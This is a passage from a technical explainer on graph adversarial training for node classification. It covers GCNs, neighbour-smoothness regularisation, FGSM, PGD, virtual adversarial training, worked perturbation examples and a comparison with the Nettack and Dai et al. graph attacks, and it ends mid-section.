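# Graph adversarial training: perturbations that break agreement between neighbouring nodes, and training on them

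## Node classification, agreement between neighbours, and standard adversarial training

In a citation graph, each node is a research paper, each edge is a citation between two papers, and each node's label is the paper's topic. Node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from the words in each paper and the links between papers. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts a node's label from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. Most GNNs rely on the fact that papers mainly cite work in their own field, so two linked papers probably share a topic.

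Feng, He and colleagues introduced graph adversarial training (GraphAT) in *Graph Adversarial Training* (2019). Applied to a citation graph, the method makes a small change to a paper's features, chosen to push its predicted topic as far as possible from the predictions for the papers linked to it. It then trains the model to keep those predictions close despite the change. GraphAT combines earlier work on smoothing predictions over a graph with adversarial training, which was first developed for image classifiers.

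### The task and the benchmark graphs

The graph $G$ has $N$ nodes, each with $F$ features. Row $x_i$ of the feature matrix $X$ contains the features of node $i$. In a citation graph, this row is usually a bag-of-words vector, with one entry for every word in a fixed vocabulary. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Only $M$ of the nodes have labels during training, and $M$ is usually far smaller than $N$. The classifier $f(x_i, G\,|\,\Theta)$ takes a node's features and the graph and returns a probability for each class, where $\Theta$ is the set of learned weights.

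In the transductive setting, the test nodes are in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels, while in the inductive setting they appear only after training. Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*, noted that transductive methods usually score higher because they can use the unlabelled test data during training. Feng and colleagues worked in the transductive setting.

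Papers in this area often use four benchmark graphs, Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and NELL. The first three are citation networks. Their labels are paper topics in Cora and Citeseer, and the type of diabetes a paper deals with in Pubmed. NELL comes from a knowledge graph, a store of facts that link entities through relations. The sizes below are from Kipf and Welling (2016), *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. The two right-hand columns measure homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, and are from Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*.

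| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Label rate | Edge homophily | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 5.2% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.6% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 0.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| NELL | 65,755 | 266,144 | 210 | 5,414 | 0.1% | – | – |

Edge homophily is simply the share of edges whose two ends have the same label. It misleads when one class dominates. If 90% of all edge ends belong to one of two classes, purely random wiring already gives a value of $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Adjusted homophily subtracts that baseline and rescales the result:

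$$h_{adj}=\frac{h_{edge}-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}$$

where $\bar p(k)$ is the share of edge ends in class $k$. The correction can be drastic: Platonov and colleagues found a graph called "questions" with edge homophily of 0.84 and adjusted homophily of 0.02. The three citation graphs keep high values either way. They are friendly territory for any method that assumes neighbours agree. The opposite property, where most edges join different classes, is heterophily.

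NELL has no homophily figure because none of its edges joins two labelled nodes. The graph is bipartite, so its 9,891 entity nodes connect only to its 55,864 relation nodes, which have no class.

The label rate is the share of nodes whose labels the model may use in training. The citation graphs have 20 training labels per class, so Cora has 140 labelled papers. Another 500 nodes are used for tuning and 1,000 for testing. NELL's nominal rate of 0.1% was applied within each class, but every class has at least one labelled entity, so at least 210 nodes are labelled, or about 0.3% of the graph. Node and edge counts differ slightly between papers. Feng and colleagues list 3,312 nodes for Citeseer, and Platonov and colleagues count slightly fewer edges in all three citation graphs after converting them to simple undirected graphs.

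These are small graphs with few labels, and accuracy on them can shift by a point or two for incidental reasons. *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a newer collection instead, citing earlier complaints about arbitrary data splits, limited size and neglect of validation sets.

### The graph convolutional network

Most of the experiments on GraphAT use the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. Each of its layers computes

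$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node, starting with the features, $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from every node to itself, so that a node's own features are included. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees $\tilde d_i$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights shared by all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, typically ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

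A layer replaces each node's row with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, then transforms the result. Node $j$ enters node $i$'s sum with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, and the weights need not sum to one. For example, a paper with three links has $\tilde d_i=4$. In its sum, its own features have weight 0.25, those of a neighbour with no other links have weight 0.35, and those of a neighbour with 99 links have weight 0.05.

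Kipf and Welling's standard model stacks two layers:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

The softmax turns each node's final row into class probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy on labelled nodes, which is the negative logarithm of the model's predicted probability for the correct class. Features move one edge per layer, so in a two-layer GCN the prediction for a paper depends on all nodes within two edges of it, called its receptive field. Unlabelled papers therefore influence the predictions for labelled ones but add no terms to the loss.

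### Two ways to make neighbours agree

Neighbour smoothness is the property that linked nodes receive similar predictions. The older way to obtain it is to put it in the loss. To the supervised loss $\mathcal L_0$ one adds a graph Laplacian penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\lambda\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2$$

The factor $A_{ij}$ removes every pair without an edge, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose a model gives two linked papers the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) over two topics. Their squared difference is $0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$, and the sum counts it twice, once in each direction. The name comes from the graph Laplacian, the matrix $\Delta=D-A$, where $D$ holds the node degrees. The penalty equals $f^\top\Delta f$ up to a factor of two.

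Kipf and Welling objected that this penalty assumes connected nodes are similar, when an edge may carry other information. They dropped it and used the graph in the GCN's averaging instead. This averaging still smooths the representations. If two papers share many neighbours, the GCN averages over much the same rows for both and gives them similar representations, whatever the loss function contains.

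*A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising* (2020) proves that GCN averaging is one step of gradient descent on a Laplacian penalty. Given node representations $S$, the goal is to find a matrix $F$ that stays near $S$ while varying little across edges, with $c$ as the weight on the smoothness term. At $F=S$, the term that keeps $F$ near $S$ has zero gradient, and the smoothness term has gradient $2cLS$, where $L=I-\hat A$ is a normalised Laplacian. A gradient descent step of size $b$ from $F=S$ therefore gives $S-2bcLS$. When $b=1/(2c)$, this equals $\hat A S$, the averaging operation of a GCN layer.

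This averaging accounts for much of the GCN's accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares GCNs with fully connected networks, which ignore the edges. A two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, while a two-layer fully connected network reached 55.9%. Even a one-layer GCN reached 70.8%.

It is less clear whether an explicit penalty adds anything on top of the averaging, which matters here because GraphAT is itself an explicit penalty. Yang, Ma and Cheng (2020), in *Rethinking Graph Regularization for Graph Neural Networks*, found "little-to-no benefit" from adding the Laplacian term to existing GNNs, and proposed a variant called P-reg. But in *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the plain Laplacian penalty raised accuracy on all seven graphs tested, from 76.6% to 78.7% on Cora and from 65.1% to 68.8% on Citeseer,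 while P-reg fell below the unregularised model on both. That unregularised model was weak, however. Feng and colleagues list 81.4% for an ordinary GCN on Cora, about five points higher, so the weaker model had more room to improve. The safest reading is that a static penalty helps some baselines, and that its benefit shrinks once the averaging works well.

### Measuring the gap between two predictions

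Squared difference is one way to compare two predictions. Adversarial methods more often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for class probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the two linked papers above, with natural logarithms,

$$D_{KL}=0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx0.365-0.139=0.226$$

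Swapping the two papers gives 0.311. The divergence is not symmetric, so a method that uses it has to fix which prediction comes first.

### Adversarial training on independent inputs

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model answer wrongly, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear unit with weights $w$ responds to a perturbed input $x+\eta$ with $w^\top x+w^\top\eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the response increases most when each entry is $\epsilon$ times the sign of its weight. The changes to individual features then all push the response in the same direction, and with $n$ features and an average weight size of $m$, they increase it by $\epsilon m n$. For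 an input with Cora's 1,433 features, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per feature, the increase is about 1.4, even though no single feature changes noticeably.

A deep network is not linear, but one can treat it as linear near a given input. This gives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step perturbation:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The gradient costs one backward pass through the network. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size a perturbation may have. If the budget instead limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, the one-step answer is $\epsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, where $g$ is the same gradient.

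Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on pixel values between 0 and 1, their network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images. They then trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on perturbed images, recomputing the perturbations as the weights changed. Error on perturbed images fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size helped very little, because the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Networks trained that way still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial images.

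Adversarial training also improved ordinary accuracy, cutting the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. Work on graphs has relied on this side effect at least as much as on the robustness, since its usual aim is better accuracy on clean test nodes.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single min-max problem:

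$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum looks for the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Fast gradient sign is a crude one-step attempt at the inner problem. The multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

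$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ pulls the point back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, but this remains a conjecture. Under the strongest attacks they ran, their PGD-trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

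This formulation has two problems when applied to graphs. First, each term in the expectation contains only one input, one label and one perturbation. Altering one photograph doesn't change the prediction for any other, but altering one node also affects the predictions for its neighbours. Second, the budget $\epsilon$ is harder to choose. For images, researchers usually set it so that a person cannot see the change, often at 8/255. Kong and colleagues pointed out that node features have no such threshold, so $\epsilon$ has to be chosen by trial and error.

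### Virtual adversarial training

The perturbations above need the correct label, because the label appears in the loss. On Cora that would restrict them to 140 papers out of 2,708. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues proposed in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), removes the restriction by putting the model's own current prediction in the label's place. Their fuller account, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), defines the perturbation as

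$$r_{vadv}=\arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\epsilon} D_{KL}\big(p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\big)$$

where $\hat\theta$ denotes the present weights, held fixed. This is the small change to $x$ that most alters what the model predicts, right or wrong. The training loss is the usual supervised loss plus $\alpha$ times the average of this divergence over all inputs, labelled and unlabelled. (This $\alpha$ is a weight, unrelated to the step size in PGD.)

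The one-step formula fails here. At $r=0$ the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is zero, which is its minimum. The gradient is therefore also zero and gives no direction for the perturbation. Standard adversarial training avoids this problem because it compares the prediction with a label, and the two almost never match exactly.

Because the divergence has zero slope at $r=0$, its curvature determines how it changes nearby. Close to $r=0$ it is approximately $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The most damaging direction is the one in which the divergence increases fastest, which is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Computing this eigenvector exactly is slow, because the time needed to find eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of rows in $H$, which is 1,433 for a paper in Cora.

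Power iteration avoids the heavy computation. It starts with a random unit vector $d$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the component along the steepest direction more than the others, so $d$ turns towards that direction. For example, suppose a two-dimensional bowl has curvature 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and $d$ starts at $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Multiplying by $H$ gives $(2.4,\,0.8)$, which rescales to about $(0.95,\,0.32)$. This single step raises the curvature along $d$ from 2.08 to 3.7, close to the maximum of 4.

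The method never has to build $H$ either. The gradient at zero is zero, so the gradient a tiny distance $\xi$ away along $d$ is approximately $\xi H d$, and one backward pass supplies it. In practice VAT nudges the input by $\xi d$, with $\xi=10^{-6}$ in the experiments of Miyato and colleagues, takes the gradient of the divergence there, and scales it to length $\epsilon$:

$$r_{vadv}\approx\epsilon\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_r D_{KL}\big(p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\big)\Big|_{r=\xi d}$$

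They found that one iteration was enough, with no substantial gain from more. The procedure takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

Searching for an adversarial direction, rather than choosing one at random, helps most when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, training with random perturbations of the same length gave a test error of 6.81%, compared with 1.36% for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the errors were 1.58% and 1.27%. A GCN on a citation graph, with 20 labels per class, is much closer to the 100-label case.

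Sun, Lin and colleagues applied VAT to GCNs in *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019), perturbing node feature vectors instead of images. The graph affects their calculation only through the GCN's averaging. The penalty compares a node's predictions with and without the perturbation, so a model could incur no penalty while assigning entirely different topics to two linked papers.

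## How a perturbation is built to break agreement between neighbours

VAT looks for the change that moves a node's prediction furthest from where it started. GraphAT looks for the change that moves it furthest from the predictions for the nodes linked to it. For node $i$, Feng and colleagues define the graph adversarial perturbation as

$$r_i^g=\arg\max_{\lVert r_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} d\big(f(x_i+r_i,\,G\,|\,\hat\Theta),\;f(x_j,\,G\,|\,\hat\Theta)\big)$$

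The vector $r_i$ is a candidate change to the node's features, with one entry per feature, so it has 1,433 entries for a paper in Cora. The function $d$ measures the gap between the model's prediction for node $i$ after that change and its prediction for a neighbour $j$, whose features stay the same. It can be any non-negative measure of that gap. Feng and colleagues suggest the KL divergence, with the perturbed node's prediction as the first argument.

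The sum runs over $\mathcal N_i$, the set of nodes that share an edge with node $i$. As in VAT, $\hat\Theta$ denotes the current weights, held fixed. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the length of $r_i$. The arg max returns the perturbation that opens the largest gap, not the size of that gap. If node $i$ has five neighbours, the sum has five terms, all of which use the same perturbation $r_i$.

This formula contains no topic labels. Labels affect the perturbation only through the model's weights, which training fitted to them. GraphAT, like VAT, can therefore compute a perturbation for every paper, labelled or not.

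Label-based adversarial training can overfit when few inputs are labelled. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) compared it with VAT on film reviews. The label-based version eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations, because it trained only on labelled reviews. VAT also used the unlabelled reviews and kept its test loss low. The dataset had 25,000 labelled reviews, far more than any of the citation graphs offers.

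### One gradient instead of a search

The maximisation has no closed-form solution for a neural network, so Feng and colleagues adapt the one-step approximation of Goodfellow and colleagues. Let $D_i(x_i)$ be the summed divergence, seen as a function of node $i$'s features. For a short step $r$,

$$D_i(x_i+r)\approx D_i(x_i)+g^\top r$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $D_i$ at $x_i$. The product $g^\top r$ can never exceed $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert$, and it reaches that value when $r$ points along $g$. The best step of length $\epsilon$ is therefore

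$$r_i^g\approx\epsilon\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_{x_i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} d\big(f(x_i,\,G\,|\,\hat\Theta),\;f(x_j,\,G\,|\,\hat\Theta)\big)$$

and it should raise the summed divergence by about $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$.

Dividing by $\lVert g\rVert$ keeps only the gradient's direction, so every node with a non-zero gradient gets a perturbation of length $\epsilon$, whether its divergence is steep or nearly flat.

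### A worked example with two nodes

Suppose a logistic regression model with two classes and two features assigns class 1 the probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot x)$, where $w=(2,-1)$. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns any score $s$ into a number between 0 and 1. The model does not average over neighbours, so each node's prediction depends only on its own features.

Node $i$ has features $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Its score is $2\times0.5-0.5=0.5$ and its probability of class 1 is 0.622. Its only neighbour has features $(1,\,0)$, a score of 2 and a probability of 0.881. The model puts both nodes in class 1, but with different confidence. The KL divergence from node $i$ to its neighbour is 0.219.

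For this model the gradient has a simple form. With $p_i$ for the node's probability and $s_i$, $s_j$ for the two scores,

$$g=p_i(1-p_i)\,(s_i-s_j)\,w$$

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.235, and the difference in scores is $0.5-2=-1.5$. The gradient is therefore $-0.353\times(2,-1)=(-0.705,\,0.353)$, with length 0.788. Rescaling it to length $\epsilon=0.1$ gives the perturbation $(-0.089,\,0.045)$.

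The perturbed node has features of about $(0.411,\,0.545)$ and a score of 0.276. Its probability of class 1 falls from 0.622 to 0.569, and its divergence from the neighbour rises from 0.219 to 0.306. The linear approximation gives an increase of 0.079, and the true increase is 0.087.

A change of the same length in another direction can leave the prediction unchanged. Adding $(0.045,\,0.089)$ to the features raises the first term of the score by 0.089 and lowers the second by the same amount, so the prediction stays at 0.622.

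In this small model, the one-step answer is exact because only movement along $w$ affects the prediction, and the divergence keeps growing as the score falls further below 2. In a deep network, the one-step answer may not be exact, because the gradient can change direction within the distance $\epsilon$.

### Labels, the model's own prediction and the neighbours as targets

The same node shows how GraphAT's perturbation differs from the label-based attack and from VAT. The table uses $\epsilon=0.1$ throughout.

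| Attack | Perturbation of node $i$ | Its probability of class 1 | Its divergence from the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.219 |
| Label-based, true class 1 | (−0.089, 0.045) | 0.569 | 0.306 |
| Label-based, true class 0 | (0.089, −0.045) | 0.673 | 0.148 |
| VAT | either of the above | 0.569 or 0.673 | 0.306 or 0.148 |
| GraphAT | (−0.089, 0.045) | 0.569 | 0.306 |

The label-based attack raises the loss on the correct answer. If node $i$ belongs to class 1, the attack lowers the probability of class 1 and moves the node's prediction away from its neighbour's, as GraphAT does. If it belongs to class 0, the attack raises the probability of class 1 and brings the two predictions closer together. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) shows that the worst perturbation for logistic regression with one feature is $\delta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(0.5-y)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta)$,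 where $\delta$ is the budget, $\hat\beta$ the fitted weight and $y$ the label. Changing $y$ from 1 to 0 therefore reverses the perturbation's direction without changing its size.

VAT can perturb a node in either direction, because its divergence near the starting point is approximately $\tfrac12 r^\top Hr$, which is the same for $r$ and $-r$. In the example, $H=p_i(1-p_i)\,ww^\top$, and the exact divergences from the node's original prediction are 0.0060 in one direction and 0.0058 in the other. The random vector $d$ that starts Miyato and colleagues' power iteration determines which direction VAT takes. Multiplying $d$ by $H$ gives a vector along $w$ if $w\cdot d$ is positive and along $-w$ if it is negative, so on average VAT moves this node towards its neighbour as often as away from it.

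GraphAT's perturbation moves a node's prediction away from its neighbour's, regardless of the node's label. It is therefore adversarial only with respect to agreement between neighbours, and it can bring the node's prediction closer to the truth when the neighbour's label is different. Suppose that node $i$ truly belongs to class 0, so the model's probability of 0.622 for class 1 is a mistake. The perturbation lowers that probability to 0.569, and with $\epsilon=0.3$ it would fall to 0.457, making the classification correct.

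The three attacks also differ in how quickly their effect grows with the budget $\epsilon$. GraphAT's divergence has a nonzero gradient at zero perturbation, so a small perturbation changes it in proportion to $\epsilon$. VAT's divergence is at its minimum there, so it grows with $\epsilon^2$. Halving the budget in the example to 0.05 roughly halves the increase in GraphAT's divergence and cuts VAT's divergence to about a quarter.

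All the perturbations in the table lie along one line because only one direction changes the prediction of a two-class linear model. With Cora's seven classes, the prediction can change in six independent ways, so the attacks can point in quite different directions, depending on the topics indicated by the label, the node's own prediction and its neighbours' predictions.

### When the neighbours already agree

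Suppose the neighbour's features were $(0.25,\,0)$ instead. Its score would be 0.5, the same as node $i$'s, and both nodes would have a probability of 0.622. The factor $s_i-s_j$ would then be zero, so the gradient would be zero and the formula $\epsilon g/\lVert g\rVert$ would divide zero by zero. An implementation that adds a tiny constant to the denominator would return a zero perturbation.

The original maximisation still has a solution, since moving node $i$ by 0.1 along $w$ in either direction produces a divergence of about 0.006. The linear approximation misses it for the same reason that it fails in VAT. VAT handles this by adding a small random perturbation before taking the gradient. Feng and colleagues do the same for unlabelled nodes when they add a VAT term to their method, but for the graph adversarial perturbation they take the gradient at the unperturbed features.

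Two nodes with different features rarely agree exactly, but they often nearly agree. If node $i$'s score is 0.5 and its neighbour's is 0.501, the gradient is tiny but not zero, and rescaling turns it into a full-length perturbation that lowers node $i$'s score. If the neighbour's score is 0.499 instead, the perturbation raises node $i$'s score by the same amount. A negligible change in either prediction can therefore reverse the perturbation from one training step to the next.

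This situation is typical early in training, when the model's predictions are close to random and nearly the same for every node. Feng and colleagues found that in the first epochs the supervised loss was about 100,000 times the graph adversarial regulariser, the term that measures the divergence between perturbed nodes and their neighbours. These perturbations already have their full length, but they can hardly be breaking any agreement that the model has learned from the graph. Feng and colleagues also saw accuracy rise faster than in ordinary training in these epochs, and attributed this to the extra training examples rather than to better regularisation.

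### When the neighbours disagree with each other

When a node has several neighbours, its gradient is the sum of one term per neighbour, and these terms can point in opposite directions. For example, node $i$ might have a second neighbour with features $(0,\,1)$, a score of −1 and a probability of 0.269 for class 1. The original neighbour, with a score of 2, contributes a gradient of $0.235\times(-1.5)\,w$, and the second contributes $0.235\times(+1.5)\,w$. These cancel, even though node $i$'s prediction differs from those of both neighbours and the summed divergence is 0.492.

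The reason becomes clear on rewriting the sum. For $n$ neighbours with predictions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and a node with prediction $p$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_j)=n\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)+C$$

Here $\bar q$ is a composite prediction whose probability for each class is proportional to the geometric mean of the neighbours' probabilities for that class. The constant $C$ measures how much the neighbours disagree among themselves, and perturbing node $i$ can't change it when there is no message passing. GraphAT therefore pushes each node away from a single composite neighbour. With two classes, the composite's score is the average of the neighbours' scores. In this example the average is $(2-1)/2=0.5$, which equals node $i$'s own score, so the gradient vanishes as it did with one neighbour in full agreement.

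When the neighbours' effects cancel, the best available perturbation would be only slightly better than the one the formula gives. Lowering node $i$'s score with $\epsilon=0.1$ would increase its divergence from the first neighbour by 0.087 but reduce its divergence from the second by 0.075, a net gain of only 0.012. No small change to the node can break agreement with all its neighbours if moving away from one brings it closer to another.

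More often, the gradients only partly cancel. If the second neighbour has a score of 0 instead of −1, the composite has a score of 1, and node $i$ moves down, away from 1. The perturbation still has full length, but it increases the node's divergence from the first neighbour by 0.087 and reduces its divergence from the second by 0.021.

Confident neighbours have the most influence on the direction. A neighbour with a probability of 0.999 has a score of 6.9, more than three times that of the neighbour at 0.881, so it shifts the average much more. One confident wrong prediction can outweigh several correct but less confident ones. The mix of neighbours also varies during training because GraphAT samples only a few per node.

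### A bag of words that matches no document

Features in the example can take any numerical value, but those in the citation graphs record which words a paper contains, so a small continuous change to them has no obvious meaning. Feng and colleagues use normalised word vectors. If normalisation scales each row to sum to one, a paper containing 20 of Cora's 1,433 vocabulary words has 20 entries of 0.05 and 1,413 zeros.

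In their published code, Feng, He and colleagues set a budget of 0.01 for the graph adversarial perturbation on Cora and Citeseer. Spread evenly over Cora's 1,433 word features, a perturbation of that length changes each entry by about 0.00026. For a paper containing 20 of these words, the 20 entries rise or fall slightly, and the other 1,413 change from zero to tiny positive or negative values, although no real paper has negative entries.

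The region that GraphAT searches is also too small to include a real edit, such as one added word, unless the paper already has many words. Adding one vocabulary word to a paper that has $n$ of them, and normalising again, moves its feature vector by $1/\sqrt{n(n+1)}$. With 20 words that is 0.049, about five times the budget of 0.01. An added word fits within the budget only if the paper already contains at least 100 different vocabulary words.

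Perturbed features are even harder to interpret in NELL. Its relation nodes have one-hot encodings, in which a single 1 identifies the relation and every other entry is 0. Perturbing such a vector produces a mixture of that relation and small amounts of many others.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had the same difficulty with text. They considered small changes to many entries inappropriate for sparse word vectors, so they perturbed word embeddings, the dense learned vectors that represent words. But a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embedding layer. They therefore presented their method only as a way to regularise a classifier, and no longer as a defence. GraphAT perturbs the sparse input itself, so the case for treating it as a regulariser is at least as strong.

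Feng and colleagues also argue, more practically, that node features often change in real applications and that these changes should not affect predictions much. But an update to a paper's abstract adds and removes whole words, while GraphAT makes tiny changes to every feature. Training on those tiny changes may still make the model steadier under such edits, but that does not follow from how GraphAT builds its perturbations.

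Sun and colleagues' sparse variant of VAT for GCNs is a partial remedy. It perturbs only specific sparse elements of each node's features, mainly to save computation. If those elements are the non-zero ones, a perturbation can change the weights of words already in a paper but can't give weight to absent ones. The perturbed features still don't match any actual document.

For an attack that respects the discrete features, one can look at Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Their method, Nettack, treats each feature as 0 or 1, so a change adds or removes a whole word, and the budget is a number of changes. Removing a word is always allowable, because it creates no new combination of words. Adding word $i$ to node $u$ has to pass a test:

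$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\sigma$$

$S_u$ is the set of words already in the paper. $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in the original data and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of different words that occur with $j$. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the highest score any word could reach. Suppose a paper has two words, a specialised one that occurs with 10 others and a common one that occurs with 1,000. The highest possible score is $\tfrac12(0.1+0.001)=0.0505$, so the threshold is about 0.025. A new word that occurs with the specialised word scores at least 0.05 and passes, while one that occurs only with the common word scores 0.0005 and fails.

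The test affects which words Nettack changes. For papers on neural networks, the leading changes with the test involved words such as "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", while those without it involved "efforts", "david" and "averages".

Newer work often represents a node's text with a language model's embedding instead of word counts, and here too a perturbation that works in feature space may not correspond to any text. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, studied attacks that add fake nodes to a graph. When the attacker could choose the fake nodes' embeddings freely, the strongest attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 87.2% to 31.1%. The researchers then converted the embeddings into text and embedded that text again. The new embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. With these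 new embeddings, the strongest attack reduced accuracy only to 71.4%.

Those attacks create whole nodes, while GraphAT slightly changes existing ones, so the figures do not measure how far GraphAT's perturbations are from real text. Lei and colleagues also point out that word-count features are sparse, so a defender who uses them can easily spot dense injected vectors. This point applies more directly to GraphAT, because a gradient perturbation that changes all 1,433 entries also makes a sparse row dense.

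*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) distinguishes attacks that edit a node's text, for example by substituting synonyms, from attacks that alter its continuous features without changing the words, such as the fast gradient sign method. GraphAT's perturbations also alter features, so resistance to them is not direct evidence of resistance to edited text.

### Why existing graph attacks were unsuitable for training

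Feng and colleagues knew of two published attacks on graph models but used neither. Nettack searches for a modified graph that maximizes the probability of some wrong class relative to a chosen target node's original class. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who may add or delete a limited number of edges to make the model misclassify the target node.

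Both methods produce a new graph for each target. Training on every node would require $N$ modified graphs, which Feng and colleagues thought would take too much memory. On Cora, one feature matrix has about 3.9 million entries, so 2,708 copies would have 10.5 billion entries and take up 42 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing only the edits would save most of that memory, since each modified graph differs from the original in a few places, but the model would still need a separate prediction for each modified graph, and the attacks would have to run again as the weights changed.

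The search also takes a lot of computation. An edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed by a small step along a gradient. A graph with $N$ nodes has on the order of $N^2$ possible edges to change, or about 7.3 million ordered pairs on Cora. Dai and colleagues reduced the search to on the order of $N$ evaluations per edge by training an agent that picks one end of the edge and then the other. Zügner and colleagues used a simplified linear model in which they could quickly update the effect of each change, and chose changes greedily, one at a time.

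Another difference is that the attacks aim to change one node's classification, whereas GraphAT trains the model to preserve agreement between neighbours, which neither attack's objective measures. The agent of Dai and colleagues gets a reward of 1 if the final prediction differs from the node's label and −1 if it matches, so it needs the node's label, which most nodes in a citation graph lack. Nettack can use the model's predicted class instead.

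GraphAT needs only one extra matrix the same size as $X$, with one perturbation per row, and Feng and colleagues compute all the rows in a single backward pass. But in a GCN, perturbations computed for all nodes at once can interact where the nodes' receptive fields overlap. *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) addresses this problem for VAT.

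## How the perturbed nodes enter training

The perturbations affect the model through an extra term in the training loss, which penalises each perturbed node for disagreeing with its neighbours. Feng and colleagues define the full GraphAT loss as

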